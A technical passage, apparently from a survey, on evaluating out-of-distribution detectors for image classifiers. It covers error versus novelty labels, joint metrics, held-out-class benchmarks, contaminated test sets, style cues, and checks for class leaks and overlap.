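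One objection to the usual evaluation is that it counts every familiar test image as in-distribution, including those the model misclassifies. If a detector flags a misclassified image, the evaluation counts this as a false alarm, even though a user would want the warning.

One experiment compared the highest softmax probability with GradNorm, a detector based on the model's gradients, using a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet and four collections of new classes. It measured FPR95, the share of new inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The highest softmax probability did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all the familiar images were included, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones were.

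This reversal probably occurs because a classifier's confidence tends to be low on images it gets wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar images has to accept many of these low-confidence ones, and it accepts new inputs along with them. Removing the misclassified images allows a stricter threshold. The result is good evidence that many of the familiar images the softmax score flagged as new were ones the classifier had misclassified, so flagging them was useful. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because each classifier now has its own set of "familiar" images.

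Zhu and colleagues found that the softmax score often matched or beat newer detectors across 45 classifiers and eight test datasets, and they suggest that researchers have overestimated the field's progress. Some detectors almost failed on one classifier and were the best on another, so a detector's score means little unless the classifier is also reported.

### Why error labels do not measure novelty

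Error labels avoid the circularity described earlier because the correct answers come from outside the model, but the labels are still specific to one model. Suppose a test contains 900 familiar inputs and 100 inputs from new classes. Model A misclassifies 90 of the familiar inputs, model B misclassifies 30, and both misclassify every new-class input. An evaluator attaches a perfect novelty detector to each model.

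| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 familiar inputs | 90 | 30 |
| Errors on 100 new-class inputs | 100 | 100 |
| All errors | 190 | 130 |
| Errors caught by a perfect novelty detector | 100 (53%) | 100 (77%) |

The detector flags the same 100 inputs in both cases. Its score rises from 53% to 77% only because B classifies familiar inputs more accurately, which is unrelated to detecting new ones.

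The two models also get different tests. Their labels differ on 60 inputs if A makes all of B's familiar errors, and on 120 if the models share no familiar errors. Percentages can make the weaker model look better. A monitor that caught 170 of A's 190 errors would score 89%, and one that caught 110 of B's 130 would score 85%, but each would miss 20 errors.

Guérin and colleagues would accept most of this, since they deliberately define scope relative to one model. They would take the 53% as a correct warning that model A is still unsafe even with a perfect novelty detector. Their argument works for monitoring a particular model, but it does not provide a way to measure novelty.

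Valentin proposes a compromise that depends less on a single model. An input counts as in-distribution if it has a correct label and models retrained with different random seeds, settings or architectures nearly all give similar predictions with reliable uncertainty estimates. The result no longer depends on one training run, but it still depends on which architectures and training methods the evaluator includes. Valentin also points out that models with a similar structure can agree on a wrong answer.

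### Scoring both targets together

A classifier in use must handle both new inputs and its own mistakes on familiar ones. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several formulations of this combined problem share the same class of optimal strategies. These strategies must trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating familiar inputs from new ones. Most existing detectors output only one score for both tasks.

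In March 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, proposed metrics for systems that use two scores. One score measures how familiar the input looks and the other how likely the predicted label is to be correct. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds. Then

precision = correct accepted predictions / all accepted predictions

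recall = correct accepted predictions / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their DS-F1 ("double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. If model A accepts all 1,000 inputs, 810 of its predictions are correct, so precision is 0.81, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.85. A perfect novelty score removes the 100 new inputs and raises F1 to 0.90. If the second score also removes all 90 familiar errors, precision reaches 1 and F1 rises to 0.95. Recall stays at 0.90 because its denominator still includes A's familiar errors.

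A companion metric, DS-AURC, covers every setting from cautious to permissive. For each share of familiar inputs the system could accept, it takes the lowest achievable risk, which is the proportion of accepted predictions that are wrong or made on new inputs. The score is the average of these risks, so lower is better.

These metrics can rank models when the separate targets give conflicting rankings. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as new, but its confidence was less useful for identifying which familiar images it had misclassified. The normally trained network scored better on both joint metrics.

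Adding a second score helped mainly with far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, the highest softmax probability alone had a DS-F1 (out of 100) of 67.42 with near-OOD inputs and 57.03 with far-OOD inputs. With the best additional score for each, these rose to 67.67 and 59.16. These gains are somewhat overstated because the thresholds are chosen on the test data, and a second score can never lower DS-F1 when the search can choose a threshold at which that score rejects nothing.

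Li, Sha and colleagues also tried a more realistic procedure, choosing thresholds on validation data with CIFAR-10 as the new inputs and then testing on handwritten digits. F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 when they chose thresholds on the test data. Using two scores still beat using the better single score, but by 1.1 points instead of 1.6.

A joint metric also depends on the model. If A and B both reject all new inputs and errors and nothing else, A's F1 is 0.95 and B's is 0.98, because B classifies more familiar inputs correctly. That difference is reasonable for choosing between complete systems, but it hides that both detect novelty equally well.

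### Choosing by purpose

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Guérin, treats novelty and model error as complementary targets. It combines three monitors for a model that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against declared operating limits. The second, an OOD monitor, flags pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges, without using the model. The third, a model-scope monitor, checks whether the model's internal features resemble those from its correct detections. Dario and colleagues would reclassify most published "OOD detectors" as model-scope monitors, because an alarm based on internal features could come from a strange input or from a model error on an ordinary one.

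The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of the errors, and all three together caught 48%. The combined gain was about three quarters of the sum of the separate gains, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. But together they also rejected correct predictions on 31.1% of all images, a loss of availability that Dario and colleagues say is still too great for safety-critical use.

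A further test shows how much detecting novelty can differ from detecting model errors. With light random noise added to the pictures, the model was wrong on 31.9% of them. The OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of the pictures, including every error but also nearly every picture the model had right. It detected noisy pictures almost perfectly, but using it to filter out errors left the landing system with almost no pictures to use.

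The target should therefore depend on the decision the test will inform. Engineers deciding whether one model is safe to use with one monitor should count errors. They should test on both familiar and new inputs, in roughly the proportions they expect in use, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Evaluators comparing how well different models or detectors identify new inputs should use external novelty labels. Those who need both answers can record whether each input is new and whether the model got it right, then report the error rate on familiar inputs alongside the novelty score. A joint metric can then help them choose between complete systems, provided the thresholds come from validation data.

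## Building a test from held-out classes

Class labels are the most common external definition of novelty. The evaluator lists the classes that a model should know, collects images of other classes, and measures how well a detector separates them from images of the known classes. The evaluator must decide which classes are known, where the new ones come from, how to sort them into near and far, how to inspect the images, and which images count as familiar at test time.

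### Declaring the known classes

A list of class names doesn't fully determine which images count as new. Most large tests use ImageNet-1K, whose classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each class is a set of near-synonyms, such as "orangutan, orang, orangutang, Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name covers only the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits three of the names but not the fourth. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as new only if it fits none of the names of any known class and no known object is visible anywhere in the picture. This rule discards some usable images, but it stops a detector from losing points for correctly recognizing a known class.

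The evaluator must also decide how broadly to define the classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles could equally be described as a classifier of animals and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class under the first description, but is an unusual-looking member of the animal class under the second.

The choice of known classes affects which detector scores best. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, compared about 40 methods. One of them, ASH, discards most of a network's late activations before computing a score. On near-OOD images, ASH had a higher AUROC than scoring by the highest softmax probability when the known classes came from ImageNet-1K (0.78 against 0.76), but a much lower one when they came from CIFAR-10 (0.75 against 0.88).

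### Removing classes or importing a dataset

Evaluators can create new classes by removing some of a dataset's classes before training. A common small test trains a model on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treats the other four as new. All the pictures come from the same collection, so a detector cannot succeed by relying on differences between cameras or websites. But every split needs its own training run, and using fewer classes makes the problem less realistic. Results can also depend on which classes the evaluator removes, which the next section discusses.

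The alternative is to keep a trained model and take test images from another dataset. The evaluator can then use one model for many tests, including a public model without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet's 1.2 million training images unchanged for this reason. But two datasets usually differ in more than their classes, and they may share some classes under different names.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImageNet-X, a large benchmark that still uses a single source. It splits ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 new classes. The researchers grouped the classes by their immediate parent in WordNet, which gave 558 groups, and divided each group between known and new. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are new.

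The detectors ranked differently on ImageNet-X than on a group of imported datasets. NegLabel, which compares a picture with the known class names and with thousands of unrelated words, had the best AUROC of nine CLIP-based methods on the imported datasets, at 0.95, but came eighth on ImageNet-X, at 0.72. CLIP probably saw both halves of ImageNet-X's classes in training, so the held-out classes are missing only from the list of names that the evaluator supplies.

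### Near and far groups

Evaluators usually report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, because a single average over foxes and aeroplanes is a poor measure of performance on either. The rule for sorting classes into these two groups should not depend on how any detector performs.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) base the groups in *ICONIC-444* on the structure of the classes. They photographed 3.1 million small objects in 444 classes with one industrial sorting machine, which drops each object past a camera against a blue background. In one task, the model knows 12 types of wheat. The other 375 food classes are near-OOD, and 51 non-food classes, such as glass and stones, are far-OOD. Since the machine and lighting stay the same, the difference between the two groups comes from the objects. However, using one machine limits the dataset to a narrow range of subjects.

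*COOkeD* (2025) describes a different convention, in which near-OOD sets differ from the familiar data only in class and far-OOD sets also differ in appearance. A good far-OOD score may therefore largely reflect differences in appearance rather than class.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses two rules:

| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Basis for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | Image content |
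| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as above | Image content |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Detector performance |

For CIFAR, the near sets show objects, as CIFAR itself does, while the far sets show digits, patterns and scenes. Zhang and colleagues thought ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for such a rule, so they grouped datasets by how well detectors did on them, with the harder ones in the near group. Detector performance doesn't affect whether an image counts as new, only whether it counts as near or far. The finding that near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction.

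Groups formed this way may not hold for other models. Pasarkar and Dieng used them in 2026 with the Swin-T network. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-hard, 0.82 on NINCO and 0.83 on Textures. NINCO is grouped with SSB-hard as near, but its AUROC was much closer to that of Textures, which is grouped as far. Reporting each dataset separately avoids this problem.

OpenOOD v1.5 also sets aside separate new classes for tuning detectors and, except on ImageNet-1K, for training them. In the first version, some of the new classes provided for training also appeared in the test, so a detector could learn them beforehand. Version 1.5 dates from June 2023 and was still the latest release in June 2026, according to Gitpedia's *OpenOOD* page. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension called OpenOOD-VLM for models like CLIP.

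### Known objects among the new images

Suppose that an evaluator imports 100 "new" images and that 20 of them really show known classes. A perfect detector ranks the other 80 above every familiar image. It cannot tell the 20 from familiar images, because that is what they are, so it gets half of those pairs right on average. Its AUROC is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

If a share c of the images labeled new is actually familiar, a perfect detector scores 1 − c/2. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts about 95% of these mislabeled ones, and the test counts them as misses.

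A worse detector can beat it. If a detector ranks a truly new image above a familiar one only 94% of the time, but ranks the 20 mislabelled images just as high as the truly new ones, its AUROC is 0.94.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked how common this contamination is by looking through 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet-1K. In three sets, over half the images contained an object from a known class. Sometimes the class itself overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the class didn't overlap but the image included a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. The third column below applies the formula to their figures. The last column gives the best result among 21 detectors that Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) attached to EVA02-L in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. EVA02-L was the most accurate of the eight ImageNet-trained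 classifiers they tested.

| Test set | Images with known objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | Best real AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The real detectors beat the "perfect" one on every row. They can only do this by giving images with known objects higher novelty scores than ordinary familiar images. On Places, this must have happened in at least 91% of pairs containing one image of each kind, even if the detector ranked every truly new image correctly. This is probably because a distant strip of hay in a landscape looks little like ImageNet's photographs of hay. Under the strict rule these high scores are false alarms, but they raise a detector's score on the test. SSB-hard and Textures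 are both part of OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark.

Contamination can also lower a better classifier's score. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer, a stronger type of network than the older ResNet-50, recognized the oranges, which are a known class. The test counted this as a failure to detect novelty. ResNet-50 misidentified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted its answer as a success.

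Removing the contaminated images improved measured performance. On Species, the share of new images that the detector wrongly accepted fell by 25.6% for the highest softmax probability and by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6% and 26.3%, respectively. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained known objects. Contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage, although removing it did not change the ranking of the two methods in this comparison.

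### Inspecting images by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose classes that did not overlap with ImageNet's and looked at every image themselves. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so they displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image. They removed any image with even a partly visible object from an ImageNet class, and any doubtful case. They also removed images that didn't show the new object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

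Detectors still had trouble with some classes. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as familiar, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. An average over all 64 classes would hide these failures. NINCO also includes simple synthetic images that any detector should catch. Mahalanobis distance on the ConvNext network accepted every plain black, white and grey image, so success on difficult new classes does not guarantee success on easy inputs.

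A single round of inspection may not be enough to establish that an image shows none of the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image using a written description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The earlier project had marked 474 of the images as showing no ImageNet class, but the annotators found an object from a known class in 197 of these and confirmed only 205 as new. In total, they confirmed 655 images as new, including one of a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

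Earlier tests used these 655 images as familiar examples. They make up only 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, so they probably changed past scores very little. The next section covers cases where a class labelled new was in the training data or fit set, an error that inspecting test images cannot reveal.

### Style instead of class

Even with clean labels, a detector may respond to the style of imported images and ignore what they show.

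In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built a score from the means and standard deviations of first-layer features in a network trained on handwritten digits. These statistics mostly reflect style, yet the score separated the digits from notMNIST, a set of printed letters, with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.89 for the network's highest softmax probability. A high AUROC on this test is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes new classes.

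Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to limit such clues. They took all their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that both sides went through the same collection process. They then removed

- every known class, along with all classes above or below it in WordNet ("frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream);
- all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently (its "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not place cattle under it);
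- classes that would count as known under a more general description of what the classifier had learned, like the cat in the earlier example;
- classes that people cannot reliably tell from known ones, such as the viola and the violin.

The last step took 20 hours of manual work, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They compared detectors on this set and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source, and averaged each detector's AUROC over 13 networks. Among the detectors, Max-Logit uses the highest raw class score, Max-Cosine uses angles between features and class weights, ViM combines features with class scores, and ASH-B is a version of ASH.

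| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B scored 0.055 higher than the softmax baseline. On ImageNet-OOD it scored slightly lower than the baseline, and no detector beat the baseline by as much as 0.01. This is good evidence that the newer detectors' advantage depends on the test set, but weaker evidence that appearance is the cause, because the two sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants.

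In a second experiment that better isolates the effect of appearance, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attached detectors to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. The detectors still flagged blurred ImageNet pictures more often than chance and tended to rate noisy pictures as more familiar than clean ones. On ImageNet-OOD they performed at about chance. Blur and noise alone can therefore change the detectors' scores, and ImageNet-OOD seems to contain few such visual cues.

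Krumpl and colleagues object that developers often pretrain networks on ImageNet-21K, so a model may already have seen ImageNet-OOD's pictures. This doesn't apply to the 13 networks in the table, which were trained only on ImageNet-1K, but it matters for anyone who uses ImageNet-OOD with other models. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar effect in NINCO and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not particularly help with the classes that NINCO shares with ImageNet-21K.

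The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet's own validation data, which removes the difference in source. The set is also much harder than NINCO or ImageNet-OOD. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each set, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images passed as familiar at the usual 95% threshold, compared with 16.9% for NINCO and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. The set's small size adds an uncertainty of less than four percentage points.

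The missing style clues and the way the images were selected may each explain part of this gap. ImageNet's annotators had already mistaken each image for a known class, and over half the images show close relatives of that class, such as another breed of the same animal. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so the classifier may have learned to label some of these "new" classes as known ones.

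### Restyled images on the familiar side

Finally, the test designer must decide how to treat images of known classes that look different from the training images, such as a painting of a dog when the training images are photos. Standard tests leave these images out. Full-spectrum testing, which Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced, counts them as familiar, so a detector loses points if it flags them as novel because of their style.

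In their digit test, the familiar side originally held 10,000 handwritten digits. They added 35,330 digits from house numbers and postal mail, and left the printed letters as the new images. The AUROC of the highest softmax probability fell from 0.89 to 0.33. The new figure is a weighted average:

full-spectrum AUROC = (share of ordinary images × AUROC against them) + (share of restyled images × AUROC against them)

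Ordinary digits made up 22% of the familiar images. If the network was the same in both tests, then 0.22 × 0.89 + 0.78 × a = 0.33, where a is the AUROC for letters against restyled digits. This makes a about 0.17, so the detector usually gave a restyled digit a higher novelty score than a letter. The combined AUROC depends on how many restyled images the evaluator adds, so it is better to report the two AUROC values separately.

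Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed a detector that subtracts the style score from a score based on the network's last layer. It scored 0.97 on the letters in the full-spectrum test but only 0.74 on photographs of textures, so removing style did not solve the problem in general.

OpenOOD v1.5 runs the same kind of test on ImageNet. Its restyled images include artistic renderings, pictures with added blur or noise, and a newly collected version of the validation set. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC dropped by more than 0.10. Using the highest softmax probability as the score, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups before choosing among them, had the smallest drop, from 0.73 to 0.66. ASH did best among the related methods that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared on this test.

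Zhang and colleagues argue that restyled images should count as familiar because a person would still recognize a dog in a blurry photo. This is right if the goal is to detect new classes. But adding these images lowered the classifier's accuracy on the familiar side from 76% to 54%, so many of the alarms that full-spectrum testing penalizes would be useful to someone who wants warnings about errors. Someone trying to detect a faulty camera would count the blurred images as new.

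In OpenOOD's version, only the familiar classes gain restyled images, which makes style misleading. Noda and colleagues restyled both the familiar and unfamiliar classes in ImageNet-X, so style gives no consistent clue. AUROC fell less, by 0.04 to 0.07 for their nine detectors, and the ranking barely changed. Part of the difference may come from the models, since theirs were all based on CLIP.

They also built versions from less artificial data. In one, the model must recognize known types of building or land use in satellite images from different years and flag unknown types. All nine detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies the full-spectrum scheme to medicine. Its restyled familiar images include some from a different imaging device.

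## Checking a held-out-class test for leaks and overlap

Inspecting the test images can reveal known objects among them, but two other faults may remain. The network may have already learned a class that is labeled as new, or a truly new class may overlap with known classes in the features the detector uses. Either fault can lower AUROC to 0.5 or below, which looks like a failure of the detector.

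### A trained class labelled as new

In July 2026 Balachandran, whose retracted correlation appeared earlier, described a leak in a test built from scanned documents. The test used LayoutLMv3, a network that sorts documents by type. The detector switched off random sets of the network's attention heads (parts that select which pieces of the input to combine) and recorded how the network's features changed, as 77 numbers per document. It then scored each document by the Mahalanobis distance of its numbers from those of the fit set.

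The new class was memos, which resemble some of the familiar documents. The AUROC was 0.326, so when a memo was paired with a familiar document, the detector rated the memo as more familiar about two thirds of the time. Two standard detectors using the network's ordinary features also did badly. Yet a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of memos and familiar documents separated the two perfectly in all five runs, so the 77 numbers contained enough information to tell them apart.

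The network had trained on memos as one of its classes, and the training memos were still in the fit set. An earlier audit by Balachandran had reported the poor result but had not found this cause.

Balachandran first kept the network and fit set and replaced the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen. The AUROC rose to 0.936, but advertisements might simply be easier to detect. The stronger test was to retrain the network without memos, in five runs, and refit the detectors:

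| AUROC for memos | Memos in training and fit set | Memos removed, network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Head-switching detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| KNN | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Retraining without résumés, forms or scientific papers also gave ordinary scores, between 0.818 and 0.891.

A leak can produce a score above or below 0.5. Suppose a fit set covers ten equally common classes, and an evaluator labels each in turn as new without changing the detector. The AUROC for cats is the average of the AUROCs for cats against each of the other nine classes. Across all ten tests, each pair of classes is compared twice, for example as cats against dogs and then as dogs against cats, and the two values sum to 1. The ten results therefore average exactly 0.5. A class close to the centre of the fit set scores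 lower, as memos presumably did, and an unusual class scores higher.

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, found a related error in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In two toxicity tasks, active molecules were the anomalies at test time. The loading code numbered the classes in the order they appeared in each file and used the second for training. Both files began with an inactive molecule, so the detectors trained only on active molecules and learned to treat them as normal. A good detector would therefore tend to score well below 0.5. Lu and Yan excluded both tasks.

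### A check that needs no retraining

Based on the memo result, Balachandran proposes suspecting a leak in any held-out-class test where a supervised probe (a classifier trained on labelled examples) has an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN scores below 0.65. If the class leaked into training, the network learned to separate it from the others, so a probe on the network's features should separate it easily. A new class that is just hard to detect should be harder for the probe too. For example, when a newsgroup classifier was trained without posts on Mac hardware, no detector scored above 0.60 on those posts, and the probe reached only 0.88.

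To test the rule, Balachandran planted 20 leaks in four image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each leak, one trained class, or a group of five, was labelled as new but its images stayed in the fit set. The test also included 32 clean settings. Twenty used the same networks and classes with the class or group removed from the fit set, and the other twelve used images from another dataset as the new ones.

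The rule caught 18 of the 20 leaks and passed 31 of the 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", which detectors scored as fairly unusual (about 0.77) even with cats in the fit set. The false alarm came from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the new data. The two datasets have similar subjects, and the scores fell just inside both thresholds, at 0.953 and 0.635. The 52 settings share four networks, so they are not independent. Even 95% confidence intervals that assume independence are wide, running from 70% to 97% for leaks caught and from 84% to 99% for clean settings passed.

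Across the 20 planted leaks, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.50, consistent with the argument above. Removing the leaked class from the fit set raised the better detector's score by more than 0.2 every time, including for cats. Balachandran considers this comparison more reliable than the fixed thresholds. But an evaluator has to find the class's examples in the fit set before removing them, and finding them proves the leak, so the comparison is more useful for showing how much the leak changed the score. The score after removal is still not a fair result for a new class, because the network learned the class during training.

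### The audit of standard tests

Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairings of familiar and new image datasets, using the same four networks. The rule raised one alarm, for the CIFAR pairing that had already caused the false alarm. Half of the 24 pairings had already served as clean settings in the validation. The audit is fair evidence that the rule seldom raises false alarms on such tests. It gives little evidence about whether the rule finds leaks, because importing a separate dataset does not put its images into the fit set.

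The probe was also of little use here because it scored 1.000 in 20 of the 24 pairings. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows why such scores are easy to get. Lee and Kang trained linear classifiers on the features of CIFAR-100 networks to separate familiar images from new ones. The average AUROC was 0.945 when the new images used for training and testing came from the same dataset, but 0.747 when the classifiers were trained on other new datasets. Much of what the classifiers had learned was how to recognize a particular dataset. A near-perfect probe score is therefore better evidence of a leak when the new class comes from the same collection as the familiar ones.

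The rule also raised no alarm when STL-10 supplied the new images for the CIFAR-10 networks, although that test has a different fault. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Balachandran counts the lack of an alarm as correct because the fit set contained no STL-10 images. If the ten classes are equally common, though, 90% of the "new" images show known classes, and a perfect detector of new classes would score 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. The real detectors reached 0.80 and 0.77, so they must have responded to other differences between the collections. Comparing the two lists of class names would reveal the overlap.

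The result also depends on which features the evaluator uses. Balachandran recommends those from just before the network's final layer, but with these the rule detected the original memo leak in only two of five runs, so passing the check does not rule out a leak. With the 77 numbers, the rule detected the leak easily, but in a trial on CIFAR-10 it gave false alarms for three of five classes that were no longer in the fit set.

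### New classes among the known ones

Detectors can score below 0.5 even when the evaluator has properly removed the new class from the training data. *GANomaly* (2018) attributed its relatively low scores on CIFAR-10 to similar pairs of classes, such as planes and birds or cats and dogs. Similarity explains why a score would fall towards 0.5, but a score below 0.5 must have another cause.

In *On Using Classification Datasets to Evaluate Graph Outlier Detection*, Zhao and Akoglu (2020) found that a detector's score can depend on which class is held out. One of their datasets contained graphs of proteins, some of them enzymes. A detector that looks for graphs in sparse neighbourhoods had an AUROC of 0.815 when non-enzymes were the outliers, but 0.186 when enzymes were. The two values sum to almost exactly 1 because the detector ranked the non-enzyme as more unusual in about 81% of enzyme/non-enzyme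 pairs, whichever class the evaluator called new.

Non-enzymes are more varied than enzymes, so their graphs are more spread out in the feature space. Because the two classes overlap, the scattered non-enzymes get high novelty scores even when they are the familiar class. If the classes were well separated, the spread wouldn't matter, and both tests would be easy.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, measure this overlap with **neighbourhood class leakage**. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a trained class has leaked into the fit set. For an input i with label yᵢ, one finds its k nearest neighbours in some feature space and computes

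ℓₖ(i) = (number of those neighbours whose label differs from yᵢ) / k

If the five nearest neighbours of a cat picture are two cats, two dogs and a deer, three of the five belong to other classes, so the picture's leakage is 0.6. A dataset's leakage is the average over all its inputs. It is 0 when every input has only neighbours of its own class, and about 0.9 when ten equally common classes are mixed at random.

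In June 2026, Ascárate and colleagues tested whether leakage predicts unstable results on three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (photographs from ImageNet). They held out each class in turn and ran three simple detectors, first on raw pixels and then on features from a generative model trained without class labels.

A split is inverted if its AUROC is below 0.5. Direction instability is one minus the share of all held-out classes that fall on the more common side of 0.5. Classes that score within a small margin of 0.5 count toward neither side but stay in the total. If five of ten classes score clearly above 0.5, four clearly below and one within the margin, the instability is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

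| Dataset and features | Class leakage | Inverted splits | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned features | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, learned features | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, learned features | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

The datasets with high leakage have many more inverted splits. But the six rows fall into just two groups, and the two Fashion-MNIST rows have nearly the same leakage with very different inversion rates. A high index can be a sign that splits will invert, but it does not predict how many. Uneven spread, which played a role in the protein example, may explain part of the difference, since the index does not measure it.

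### Why flipping the score is no remedy

Reversing a detector's scores changes an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.65, but it can make the detector worse on other classes. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 when trucks are the new class and 0.35 when birds are, reversing every score raises the result for birds to 0.65 but lowers the result for trucks to 0.30. Reversing the scores only for birds avoids this loss, but the user would have to know in advance that the next new input will be a bird. Choosing the better direction for each class after seeing the labels would give even a useless detector an average above 0.5.

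Averaging over classes hides the problem. The protein detector consistently favours one class, but its two scores average 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether the detector or the test is at fault. Qiu, Kloft and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar in Graph-level Anomaly Detection*, treat this "performance flip" as a weakness that a better detector should overcome. Ascárate and colleagues reply that a detector can score above 0.5 on a labelled split by exploiting dataset quirks, without any consistent measure of what is unusual. They regard tests with high leakage as stress tests that depend on the feature space.

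Overlap depends on the features as well as the classes, so better features can reduce it. A detector that scores well on every held-out class with one fixed direction has dealt with the problem on that dataset, but good results on a few chosen classes are not enough to show this. A low score on a properly held-out class is still a failure to detect that class, so the evaluator should report it.

### Why the overlap index missed the leaks

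Balachandran also tried neighbourhood class leakage on the 52 validation settings, using only two labels, familiar and new. The measure separated leaked from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Average leakage for the images labelled new was 0.087 in the leaked settings and 0.094 in the clean ones.

The index is computed from the test images alone, without the fit set. The networks had learned to group each class together, so a leaked cat had mostly cats for neighbours and its measured leakage was low. Twenty of the clean settings also differed from the leaked ones only in the fit set, so the index could not distinguish them. The result was low because the index does not suit the task, and an evaluator needs separate checks for leaks and overlap.

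### Keeping the labels independent

Both checks can use the features of the model under test. Running them does not change any novelty labels, but if an evaluator dropped every held-out class that overlaps with the known classes in those features, the test would depend on the model again. For the earlier network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, this would probably remove dogs, which would raise the network's average score.

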